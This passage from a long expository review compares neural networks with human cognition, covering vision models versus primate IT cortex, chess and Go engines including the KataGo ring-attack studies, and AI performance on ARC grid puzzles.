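With α at 1, the tenth dimension has a tenth of the first one's variance. With α at 1.5, it has about a thirty-second, so fewer dimensions account for most of the activity. At the highest values of α, the share of the network's variance that IT recordings explained rose from 12% to 29%. The researchers combined the two directions into one score,

two-way score = 2*FR*/(*F* + *R*)

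where *F* is the share of the brain's variance that the network explains and *R* is the share of the network's variance that the brain explains. If *F* is 50% and *R* is 12%, the score is only 19%, because a low value in either direction pulls it down.

The two-way score rose from about 20% to 31%. By the same formula, *F* must have fallen from about half or more to roughly a third, although the researchers call the loss modest. Part of the gain may have arisen because a network with fewer important dimensions is easier to predict from brain recordings. The experiment shows that training can change the asymmetry, but a more symmetrical network isn't necessarily a better model of IT.

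### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers can also study human representations without recording from the brain, by asking people which of three pictures is the odd one out. Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million such judgements on photographs of 1,854 different objects. They found that a small set of dimensions could account for the judgements. In this kind of model, each object has a value of zero or more on each dimension, such as how animal-like it is, and two objects are similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. If *S* is the similarity of a pair, the probability that a person chooses *a* from the objects *a*, *b* and *c* is

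*p*(*a*) = e^*S*(*b*,*c*) / [e^*S*(*a*,*b*) + e^*S*(*a*,*c*) + e^*S*(*b*,*c*)]

Suppose a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, and a hammer has a similarity of 0 to both. The probability of choosing the hammer is then 7.4/(1 + 1 + 7.4), or about 79%.

A group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences applied the same approach to several image networks and found that the networks' dimensions mostly reflected visual properties, while people's depended more on what an object is. A network could therefore group a white plate with a white ball, where a person would group the plate with a fork. The task given to people may contribute to this difference, because people asked to compare objects are likely to think about what the objects are for.

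Members of the group have since extended the work to 162 networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026). They described each network by 50 dimensions, based on 22,248 pictures of the same 1,854 objects. They scored each dimension by how closely it reappeared in the other networks, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. The highest score was 0.54. Repeating the analysis of a single network from different random starting points typically gave a match of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied considerably from network to network.

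The researchers asked online volunteers to look at the pictures with the highest values on a dimension and say what they had in common. People could recognise no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped objects at least partly by meaning, such as animals or food. The two studies are therefore compatible, because networks represent many visual properties, but what they have in common is largely about kinds of object.

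Networks with more widely shared dimensions also predicted IT recordings better (a correlation of 0.74 across networks) and human odd-one-out choices better (0.76). This is good evidence that networks and primates share some representations, but these account for only part of how either represents objects. When Mahner and colleagues used only the more widely shared half of each network's dimensions, they predicted 42% of people's choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Predicting each person's choice from what most other people chose would be right about 68% of the time. The less shared dimensions contributed as much as the others to how similar two pictures were in a network's representation.

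No single design choice explains the shared dimensions. Architecture, training set size and ImageNet accuracy had no reliable effect on how widely dimensions were shared. In one set of networks that differed only in their training task, those that learned to classify objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those that learned simpler visual tasks. Further training on human similarity judgements made the dimensions more widely shared in eight of nine networks. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the dimensions reflect the structure of the visual world, which would explain why brains have them too.

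### How much a good fit proves

Most of these comparisons rely on flexible fitting, which can make different systems look similar. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) found that many networks predicted the brain about equally well despite clear differences in their representations. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) found that an untrained network with random weights sometimes scored about as high as a trained one, although the two predicted different parts of the brain's response. Even language models can predict the human brain's responses to pictures from the pictures' captions. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) reports much the same result in macaques, which have no language. This counts against the view of some researchers that the human result is a sign that language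 shapes human vision.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often a flexible fit picks the wrong network. They fitted 20 networks to the human odd-one-out judgements, then used each network to generate artificial judgements with as much random variation as people show. They then refitted all 20 networks to each set of artificial judgements. The network that generated a set should have predicted it best, but it did so less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million judgements, and less than half the time with 100,000. A less flexible fit identified the right network more often but predicted the judgements less accurately. The study covers only behaviour, so the problem could be larger or smaller with brain recordings.

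A method for comparing a network with a brain can be too strict, because brains also differ from one another. One person may have twice as many cells in the cortex as another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the strictest method that still works between two brains. Pairing individual cells or recording points failed this test in both mice and people. Weighted sums did much better and still distinguished different brain areas. They should be used in both directions, since each brain's responses can be predicted from the other's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard, under which a network should differ from a brain no more than brains differ from one another.

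This supports Muzellec and Kar's decision to test both directions. It also makes it harder to interpret the reversal that Linsley and colleagues found, because Brain-Score tests only how well networks predict the brain. A review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, described in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), recommends another remedy, which is to test networks on images for which they make different predictions. Their predictions for ordinary photographs are often too similar to tell the networks apart.

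### Feedback and late responses

Most image networks process a picture in a single forward pass, but the ventral stream also has many connections that run backwards or sideways. These form loops, so an area can keep processing a picture after the first signals have arrived. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for signs that such loops help with recognition in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*. They showed 1,320 images for a tenth of a second each to 88 people and two monkeys, and gave the same images to AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The monkeys did far better than AlexNet on 266 of the images and about equally well on another 149.

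The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For images that both the monkeys and AlexNet could identify, it took about 115 milliseconds from the image's appearance before the object could be decoded from the recordings as reliably as the monkeys identified it. For images that were hard for AlexNet, it took about 145 milliseconds. The cells began responding equally early to both sets, so the extra 30 milliseconds didn't come from a delay on the way to IT. One-pass networks explained about 50% of the variance in the first part of the response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, when many of the hard images were becoming decodable.

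Loops would explain both the delay and the poor predictions. If *x* is the input to an area and *h*(*t*) is its activity at step *t*, a loop computes

*h*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*W* · *x* + *R* · *h*(*t*))

where *W* and *R* are sets of weights and *f* is the simple rule that each unit applies to its sum. Running the loop four times does the same work as four layers that share the weights *R*. A brain can therefore get more processing out of the same cells by taking longer, while a one-pass network needs more layers. In keeping with this, both very deep networks and shallower networks with loops predicted the late responses better than ordinary ones did.

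The hardware explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly, because they never blocked the feedback connections to see whether the hard images became unrecognisable. The success of very deep networks also suggests that the brain and a network can carry out similar steps on different hardware. Loops may affect how a system fits those steps into the available space and time more than they affect the steps themselves.

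### The cost of wiring

Long connections take up space in the brain and use a lot of energy. Placing cells that work together close to one another can save both. In the visual cortex, neighbouring cells do tend to respond to similar things. The units of an ordinary network have no such arrangement, because a unit's position makes no difference to the calculation.

Researchers can impose an arrangement by giving each unit a position on an imaginary sheet and adding a spatial term to the training error:

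*L* = *L*(task) + α · *L*(spatial)

The spatial term is high when nearby units respond differently, and α (unrelated to the α above) sets its strength. Thobani and colleagues compared brain scans of people looking at photographs with networks trained at different values of α. All the networks predicted brain activity about equally well, but brain activity predicted the networks with α at 0.25 or 0.5 clearly better than those with no spatial term.

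This is the most direct evidence that a physical constraint of the brain affects how it represents objects, because the researchers varied the constraint and kept the training task the same. But the spatial term is only a stand-in for wiring cost, since it rewards similarity between neighbours and doesn't measure connection length. The term may also make a network's activity simpler and so easier to predict, as in Kostousov and colleagues' experiment.

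### How chips influence architecture

The chips used for AI also suit transformers better than networks with loops, because the chips do many calculations at once and each step in a loop has to wait for the one before. Linsley and colleagues note that attempts to give networks feedback like the brain's have been hard to scale up for this reason. In their comparison of public networks, the match with IT began to decline with TResNet, a version of ResNet redesigned to run efficiently on such chips. In the Brain-Score comparison, the network at the peak had loops.

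Two networks are far too few to show that the choice of chips caused the decline. Conwell and colleagues found that transformers and older image networks predicted brain activity about equally well when other factors were the same, while the choice of training images made the largest and most consistent difference. Chips have probably influenced which architectures developers build, but training images seem to matter more for how closely networks match the brain. A fairer test would train very large networks with and without loops on the same images, but the chips make this expensive.

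### Whether brains learn as networks do

Networks and brains may also differ in how they learn. During training, a program works out how each part of a network contributed to the error by starting at the last layer and moving back towards the first. This is called backpropagation. If *h*ₖ is the activity of layer *k*, then

∂*L*/∂*h*ₖ = ∂*L*/∂*h*ₖ₊₁ · ∂*h*ₖ₊₁/∂*h*ₖ

so the error signal for each layer depends on the signal for the layer above it. In its standard form, the method needs backward connections that mirror the strengths of the forward ones, and the cortex doesn't appear to have them. Theorists have proposed versions that avoid this requirement, but in these, too, error signals would travel from higher areas to lower ones.

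In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in people. They calculated the error signals that photographs produced in DINOv3, a network that learned from unlabelled images, and tested whether those signals could predict the brain activity of people looking at the same photographs. Scans of eight people showed where the activity occurred, and magnetic recordings from four others showed when.

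The error signals predicted some brain activity that the network's ordinary activity could not, especially in higher visual areas. But if the brain used backpropagation, the signals for the last layers should have matched brain activity first, followed by those for earlier layers. Instead, the signals for all layers matched best at the same moment, when the last layer's ordinary activity also matched best. The spatial order didn't fit backpropagation either, since early visual areas tended to match the error signals from late layers.

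Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and networks probably learn by different mechanisms. The evidence is indirect because scanners can't detect changes in individual connections, and people looking at photographs may not be correcting the same kind of error as the network. The spatial pattern was also weak, with a correlation of −0.27. Even if the conclusion is right, different ways of learning can still lead to similar representations. DINOv3's ordinary activity followed the brain's order in both space and time, with early layers matching early visual areas and later layers matching higher ones.

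## Chess and Go

To choose a move in chess or Go, a player has to recognize what matters on the board and then plan ahead by working out where a move would lead. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. Researchers have since examined how people and programs choose their moves.

### What chess masters recognise

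In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. According to *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, grandmasters and the less skilled candidate masters mentioned about the same number of moves, but the grandmasters found better ones sooner. Critics have faulted the small sample and the choice of participants. If the result is right, grandmasters don't owe their strength to considering more moves.

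De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters did far better than weaker players. William Chase and Herbert Simon later compared this task with one in which players copied a position that stayed in view. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* recounts that masters placed the pieces in larger groups than weaker players did. Chase and Simon concluded that each item a master holds in mind is a chunk of several pieces, and that masters hold no more items than weaker players do. With four items in mind, a master whose chunks contain four pieces each could place 16 pieces, while a beginner who remembers each piece separately could place four. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* adds that masters know larger templates, which have a fixed core and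 slots for the pieces that vary. One estimate, in *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems*, is that an expert knows about 10,000 patterns.

The classic finding is that chess masters lose their large memory advantage when pieces are placed at random, which would not happen if they simply had better memories. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined results from several fields and found that experts keep a moderate advantage on random material. They argue that a few small chunks still occur by chance in a shuffled position. This fits Chase and Simon's theory better than the idea that experts grasp a position as a whole.

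Chunks also help players choose a move, because they learn which moves tend to be good in which patterns. Bilalić and colleagues found that players who specialised in certain openings remembered positions and solved problems much better when the positions came from those openings. The difference was large enough that a grandmaster outside her own openings would play like a master. Human chess skill therefore depends heavily on what a player has studied.

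Masters also look ahead. They imagine a candidate move, the opponent's reply and their own next move, judge the resulting position, and then try another candidate. Psychologists usually estimate that they examine fewer than 100 positions per move. Planning depth is easier to measure in simpler games. Collins and colleagues cite an estimate that people who had played four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board for hours looked about five moves ahead, whereas their own novices were best described as looking one move ahead. The five-move estimate comes from fitting a search program to people's choices, so it is indirect evidence of how they think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that chess players think longer when further thought is worth more.

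### Engines with and without search

Chess programs use tree search, which means examining possible moves, the replies to them and so on, before choosing. A position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four turns ahead by brute force would mean examining 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions. Classical engines such as Stockfish save work by dropping lines that cannot matter. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves White a pawn ahead whatever Black does. It then examines move B and finds a reply that wins White's rook. It can drop B without checking Black's other replies, because Black needs only one good answer. At the end of each line, Stockfish 8 scored the position with a formula written by programmers, which added up points for pieces, mobility, king safety and so on. (Newer versions use a small neural network for this.)

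AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, has no such formula. Its network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search uses both to decide what to examine next. At each position it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average estimate for the positions examined so far after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and *N* is 100. If the search has tried a move 79 times, and the move has an average of 0.2 and a probability of 50%, it scores 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.26. If the search has tried another move 4 times, and that move has an average of 0.1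 and a probability of 10%, it scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the search tries it next. The rule favours moves that look good but also returns the search to moves it has rarely tried.

The network learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts it to predict both the moves the search selected and the result of each game. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

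A trained network can also play without any search. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. Its network alone, with one forward pass per move, has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

| Player | How it judges a position | Positions examined |
|---|---|---|
| Chess master | Patterns learned from play and study | Usually fewer than 100 per move |
| Stockfish 8 | Formula written by programmers | About 60 million per second |
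| AlphaZero | Network trained by self-play | About 60,000 per second |
| Leela's network alone | Network trained on an earlier version's searches | One per move |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish although it examined only a thousandth as many positions per second. Its search is closer in size to a human master's, but AlphaZero still examines hundreds of times more positions in one second than a master does in choosing a move.

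### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so any human ideas in its network must have come from the rules and its own play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for such ideas with probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a property of the input from a network's activity. Using positions from human games, the researchers trained a separate probe for each of many concepts at every layer and at many stages of training. The concepts included material (the total value of a side's pieces), king safety and whether a player could capture the opponent's queen.

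Many of the concepts could be read from the trained network much more easily than from the raw input or an untrained network, so training had made the information more accessible. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the difference between the players' numbers of each type of piece. During training, the resulting piece values converged on roughly those that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five. Material became important first, followed by king safety and mobility. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached a similar view by studying games between early versions of the program before seeing the other results.

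The probes don't show whether AlphaZero uses these concepts. Most concepts became readable in the first half of the network, then stayed about as readable or became less so. The researchers couldn't explain most of the patterns they found in later layers. These layers might represent concepts that people lack, or they might turn a judgement of the position into a choice of move.

AlphaZero and humans differ more clearly in how their openings changed over time. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits, where an even choice among *k* moves counts as log₂ *k*. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits, an even choice among all 20 legal moves, and narrowed to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven moves. Recorded human play instead widened from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone moved the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to between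 three and four moves. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human record comes mostly from strong players who built on one another's ideas, while AlphaZero's includes its own beginner stage.

Separate training runs of AlphaZero also produced networks that favoured different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of four runs ended up giving one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two gave the second reply nearly as much. All four used the same hardware, architecture and training method, so none of these alone determines which openings a network will favour.

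### Looking ahead within a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela's network represents future moves as well as patterns in the current position, even when it plays without search. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so researchers can examine the activity for one square at a time.

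The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on both boards, and copied the activity for one square from the run on the changed board into the run on the original.

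The square on which the third move would land was unusually important. Copying its activity at a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so this would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the activity of even the most influential unrelated square reduced them by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

The researchers then found part of the mechanism. Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads. One head in Leela often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Blocking this connection reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares according to how particular pieces move, and one group of them appeared to compute which moves a piece such as a rook could make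 from its future square. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth move (the player's own third) and, with much weaker results, to the seventh (the player's fourth). He also examined 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the activity for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it compares alternatives. The head that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head mattered more in other positions.

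These interventions make it hard to argue that the network responds only to the current position, but Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching, and neither study gives a full account of the algorithm. The puzzles were also unusually tactical, and most involved a sacrifice. Human masters look ahead too, but they imagine one position after another and can keep going for several minutes. Leela's network processes all the squares at once and must finish its computation in 15 layers. The fixed number of layers probably limits how far ahead it can look, but neither study tested this by varying the number.

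### Do the deeper layers become alien?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) draws a stronger contrast with people. The researchers studied an 18-layer transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight on a well-protected advanced square, in positions labelled by experts. The best type of probe was right about 80–85% of the time in the early layers for the clearest concepts, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. The researchers conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do and that deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

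Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from Chess960 to test whether the network had learned general principles. This form of chess shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces, which makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. The best probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 72% for the well-placed knight, and from 77% to 73% for control of the centre. The researchers put the general drop at 10–20%, but in the individual results they report, accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points. They note that the network plays Chess960 at close to amateur level.

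This evidence doesn't justify the word "alien". A concept may fade from the later layers because the network has already used it and only has to choose a move. The researchers didn't intervene to see which information the move depended on. They didn't test people either, and people also play worse outside the openings they know. The poor play in Chess960 is better evidence of a difference, since a grandmaster who drops to master level is still much stronger than an amateur.

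### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that people already had names for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which corresponds to scoring about 61% against the weaker one. The two versions differed in what AlphaZero had learned late, which was more likely to be advanced.

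For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. If *z*⁺ is the network's activity at some point along the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activity at the same point along a rejected one, they looked for a list of weights *v* for which

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every point, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. This leaves a few units whose weighted activity distinguishes the preferred plan. The researchers call such a direction a concept. They also allowed the opposite case, in which the plan avoids something.

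Most of these directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another program could learn. They found more positions in which the same direction favoured AlphaZero's plan, and trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of them. Before training, this student chose the same move as the full program less than a fifth of the time. The researchers then tested it on positions it had not seen and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

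The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and human grandmasters' games through the network and checked which set of activity patterns could better reconstruct each concept. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing this filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a person may still have thought of it.

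Finally, four of the world's top grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
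|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This trade loses three points by the usual count, and it would have lost the game if Black had not made that pawn move.

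Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the evidence makes it hard to claim more. The study used only about four puzzles per concept before teaching and four after, and some may have been easier than others. The player who began with no correct answers improved most, as chance alone would tend to produce. The grandmasters may also have learned a more general lesson, to look for strange moves. A control group that studied random AlphaZero solutions would have tested this, but the researchers used such a control only for their artificial student. People also learned a machine's strategy by watching it in the reward game, and that evidence is stronger because participants were randomly assigned.

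Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters missed these plans because people learn principles about which ideas apply in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. Putting less weight on material is compatible with AlphaZero's ordinary piece values, which are averages over many positions. People also play to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses or lack of time, whereas AlphaZero learned to play the best move. The 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also mentions differences in time and computing capacity. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

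### KataGo and the circular group

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling every empty point next to it. Players therefore have to constantly judge which groups are safe. KataGo, a program trained by self-play, as AlphaZero was, is much stronger overall than the best human players. But it can lose a large ring-shaped group in a situation that human players handle easily.

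Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its moves, but during play it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so that KataGo lost under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained the attacker again, it learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so the program plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring.

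The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any person, the attacker still won 95.7% of games. At 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72%. Yet the attacker loses even to amateurs, so the ranking is circular: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the attacker. Strong human players have also learned the attacker's strategy and can use it to beat several other top programs without a computer's help.

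KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a version from December 2023 still lost 65% of games to a retrained attacker when examining 4,096 positions per move. After the developer added more examples, the researchers retrained the attacker again, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The new attack used a larger, oblong ring. Training on examples helped, but KataGo hadn't learned a rule that covers rings in general. Image classifiers trained on adversarial images have a similar problem.

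Self-play is the most obvious possible cause. KataGo learns from positions that arise when it plays itself, and two copies with the same blind spot will rarely exploit it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so real training covers almost none of them. The attack also works on other programs trained this way, which fits the explanation. But a lack of examples can't fully explain the weakness, because it persisted after training on examples.

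Another proposed explanation is the network's architecture. KataGo's layers combine information from neighbouring points, so information about a long group has to spread along it step by step. If the group forms a ring, the same information could travel all the way round and be counted twice, which would make the group look safer than it is. The 2024 study also tested a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly, and a newly trained attacker beat that too. KataGo's architecture may contribute to the weakness, but the weakness can occur without it.

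People probably avoid the mistake because they learn the capture rule explicitly and can apply it to any shape, by following the ring with their eyes and counting the empty points next to it. None of these studies tested that explanation. People may have blind spots too, but nobody can search for them by training an attacker for millions of games against a fixed copy of a grandmaster.

### What search speed and self-play each explain

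Search speed best explains the difference between people and classical engines. Stockfish 8 used largely human ideas about what makes a position good, but it applied them to 60 million positions a second. No brain could do that, so people have to rely on patterns to choose a few moves worth examining. Griffiths attributes people's reliance on subgoals to the same limit.

Speed explains less about AlphaZero and Leela. Leela's network plays very well with one pass per move, and KataGo's is competitive with top professionals without search. KataGo still lost most of its games to the ring attack when it searched 10 million positions per move instead of 4,096. The search relies on the network to choose which lines to examine and to judge how they turn out, so it inherits the network's mistakes.

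Self-play explains these cases better. It explains why AlphaZero isn't bound by human opening habits, and probably part of its willingness to give up material. It also helps explain why such strong programs have a weakness that an amateur can understand. But it can't explain why the 270-million-weight network differs from people, because that network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, not from playing itself.

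The two explanations also overlap, because self-play on this scale needs fast hardware. AlphaZero's developers reported that it played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. Each network also learned from the results of earlier searches, so it can judge positions without repeating those searches. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train identical networks on human games and on self-play, give them the same amount of search, and compare both their concepts and their blind spots.

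## Grid puzzles and analogies

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a solver handles unfamiliar rules. Skill at a game like chess is poor evidence of this ability, because a program can practise the same game millions of times. Each ARC puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares, each paired with a changed version. The solver has to work out the rule behind the changes and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on ideas that people have from very early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

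### A rule and a shortcut

People usually see the puzzles as pictures. Language models usually receive them as text, with a digit for each of the ten colours. In this invented puzzle, 0 is black, 1 is blue, 2 is red, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

```
              Before       After

Example 1     2 2 0 0      2 2 0 0
              0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
              0 0 1 1      0 0 0 0

Example 2     0 4 4 0      0 4 4 0
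              0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
              3 3 0 0      0 0 0 0

New grid      0 0 1 1         ?
              0 0 0 0
              4 4 0 0
```

Most people would probably see that the lower of the two bars disappears, and would keep the blue bar in the new grid. But in both examples the upper bar also has the higher number, so the rule "keep the colour with the higher number" fits just as well. In the new grid, that rule keeps the yellow bar. Someone looking at a picture couldn't find this shortcut, because they would see the colours and not the numbers that encode them.

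A shortcut can also give the right answer. "Clear the bottom row" fits both examples and works on the new grid, but it would fail if the lower bar were in the middle row.

### Scores on the ARC tests

The best program in a 2024 ARC competition solved about 54% of the puzzles. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a different set (Beger, Yi and colleagues, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025). People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

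The current version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder reported that the best of the leading models scored 0.37% at launch. The score compares a player's number of moves with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so a player that needs twice as many moves as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit.

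By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under standard conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score, 99.9%, came when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The March and September scores are not strictly comparable because the baseline changed from the second-best of ten first-time players to the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the original baseline as so strict that one unlucky early choice could dominate a score. However, the change in baseline is too small to explain the rise in scores.

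People can solve all the games, but GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels. It kept short, symbolic notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position. When it could also run code, it wrote maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human players had no notepad or code, and someone watching the screen has little need to write down coordinates. The test may have contributed to this difference by making the model depend on its notes. The move count leaves out any thinking between moves, so we can't tell from it whether the model and the players reasoned alike.

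### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it, so Beger and colleagues asked for the rule as well as the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style problems built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested three leading models of 2025 and compared them with people from an earlier study, who had seen the puzzles as pictures.

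| Solver | Correct from text | Correct from images | Correct from images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 5% | 7% |
| People | Not tested | 73% | Not tested |

Claude's text score would have been 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. The human figure counts only first attempts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives a higher figure of 91% for people on the same benchmark, probably because it allows more than one attempt.

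The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the concept behind the puzzle. An unintended rule fits all the examples but misses the concept, and a wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. The next table covers only correct answers. The models worked from text and could use Python.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
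| o3 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

When unclear rules are excluded, people gave the intended rule 91% of the time. The gap between people and the models depends on how many of those unclear rules were intended ones. If none were, people did no better than o3. The gap is probably real, but the models also stated the intended rule in most of their correct answers.

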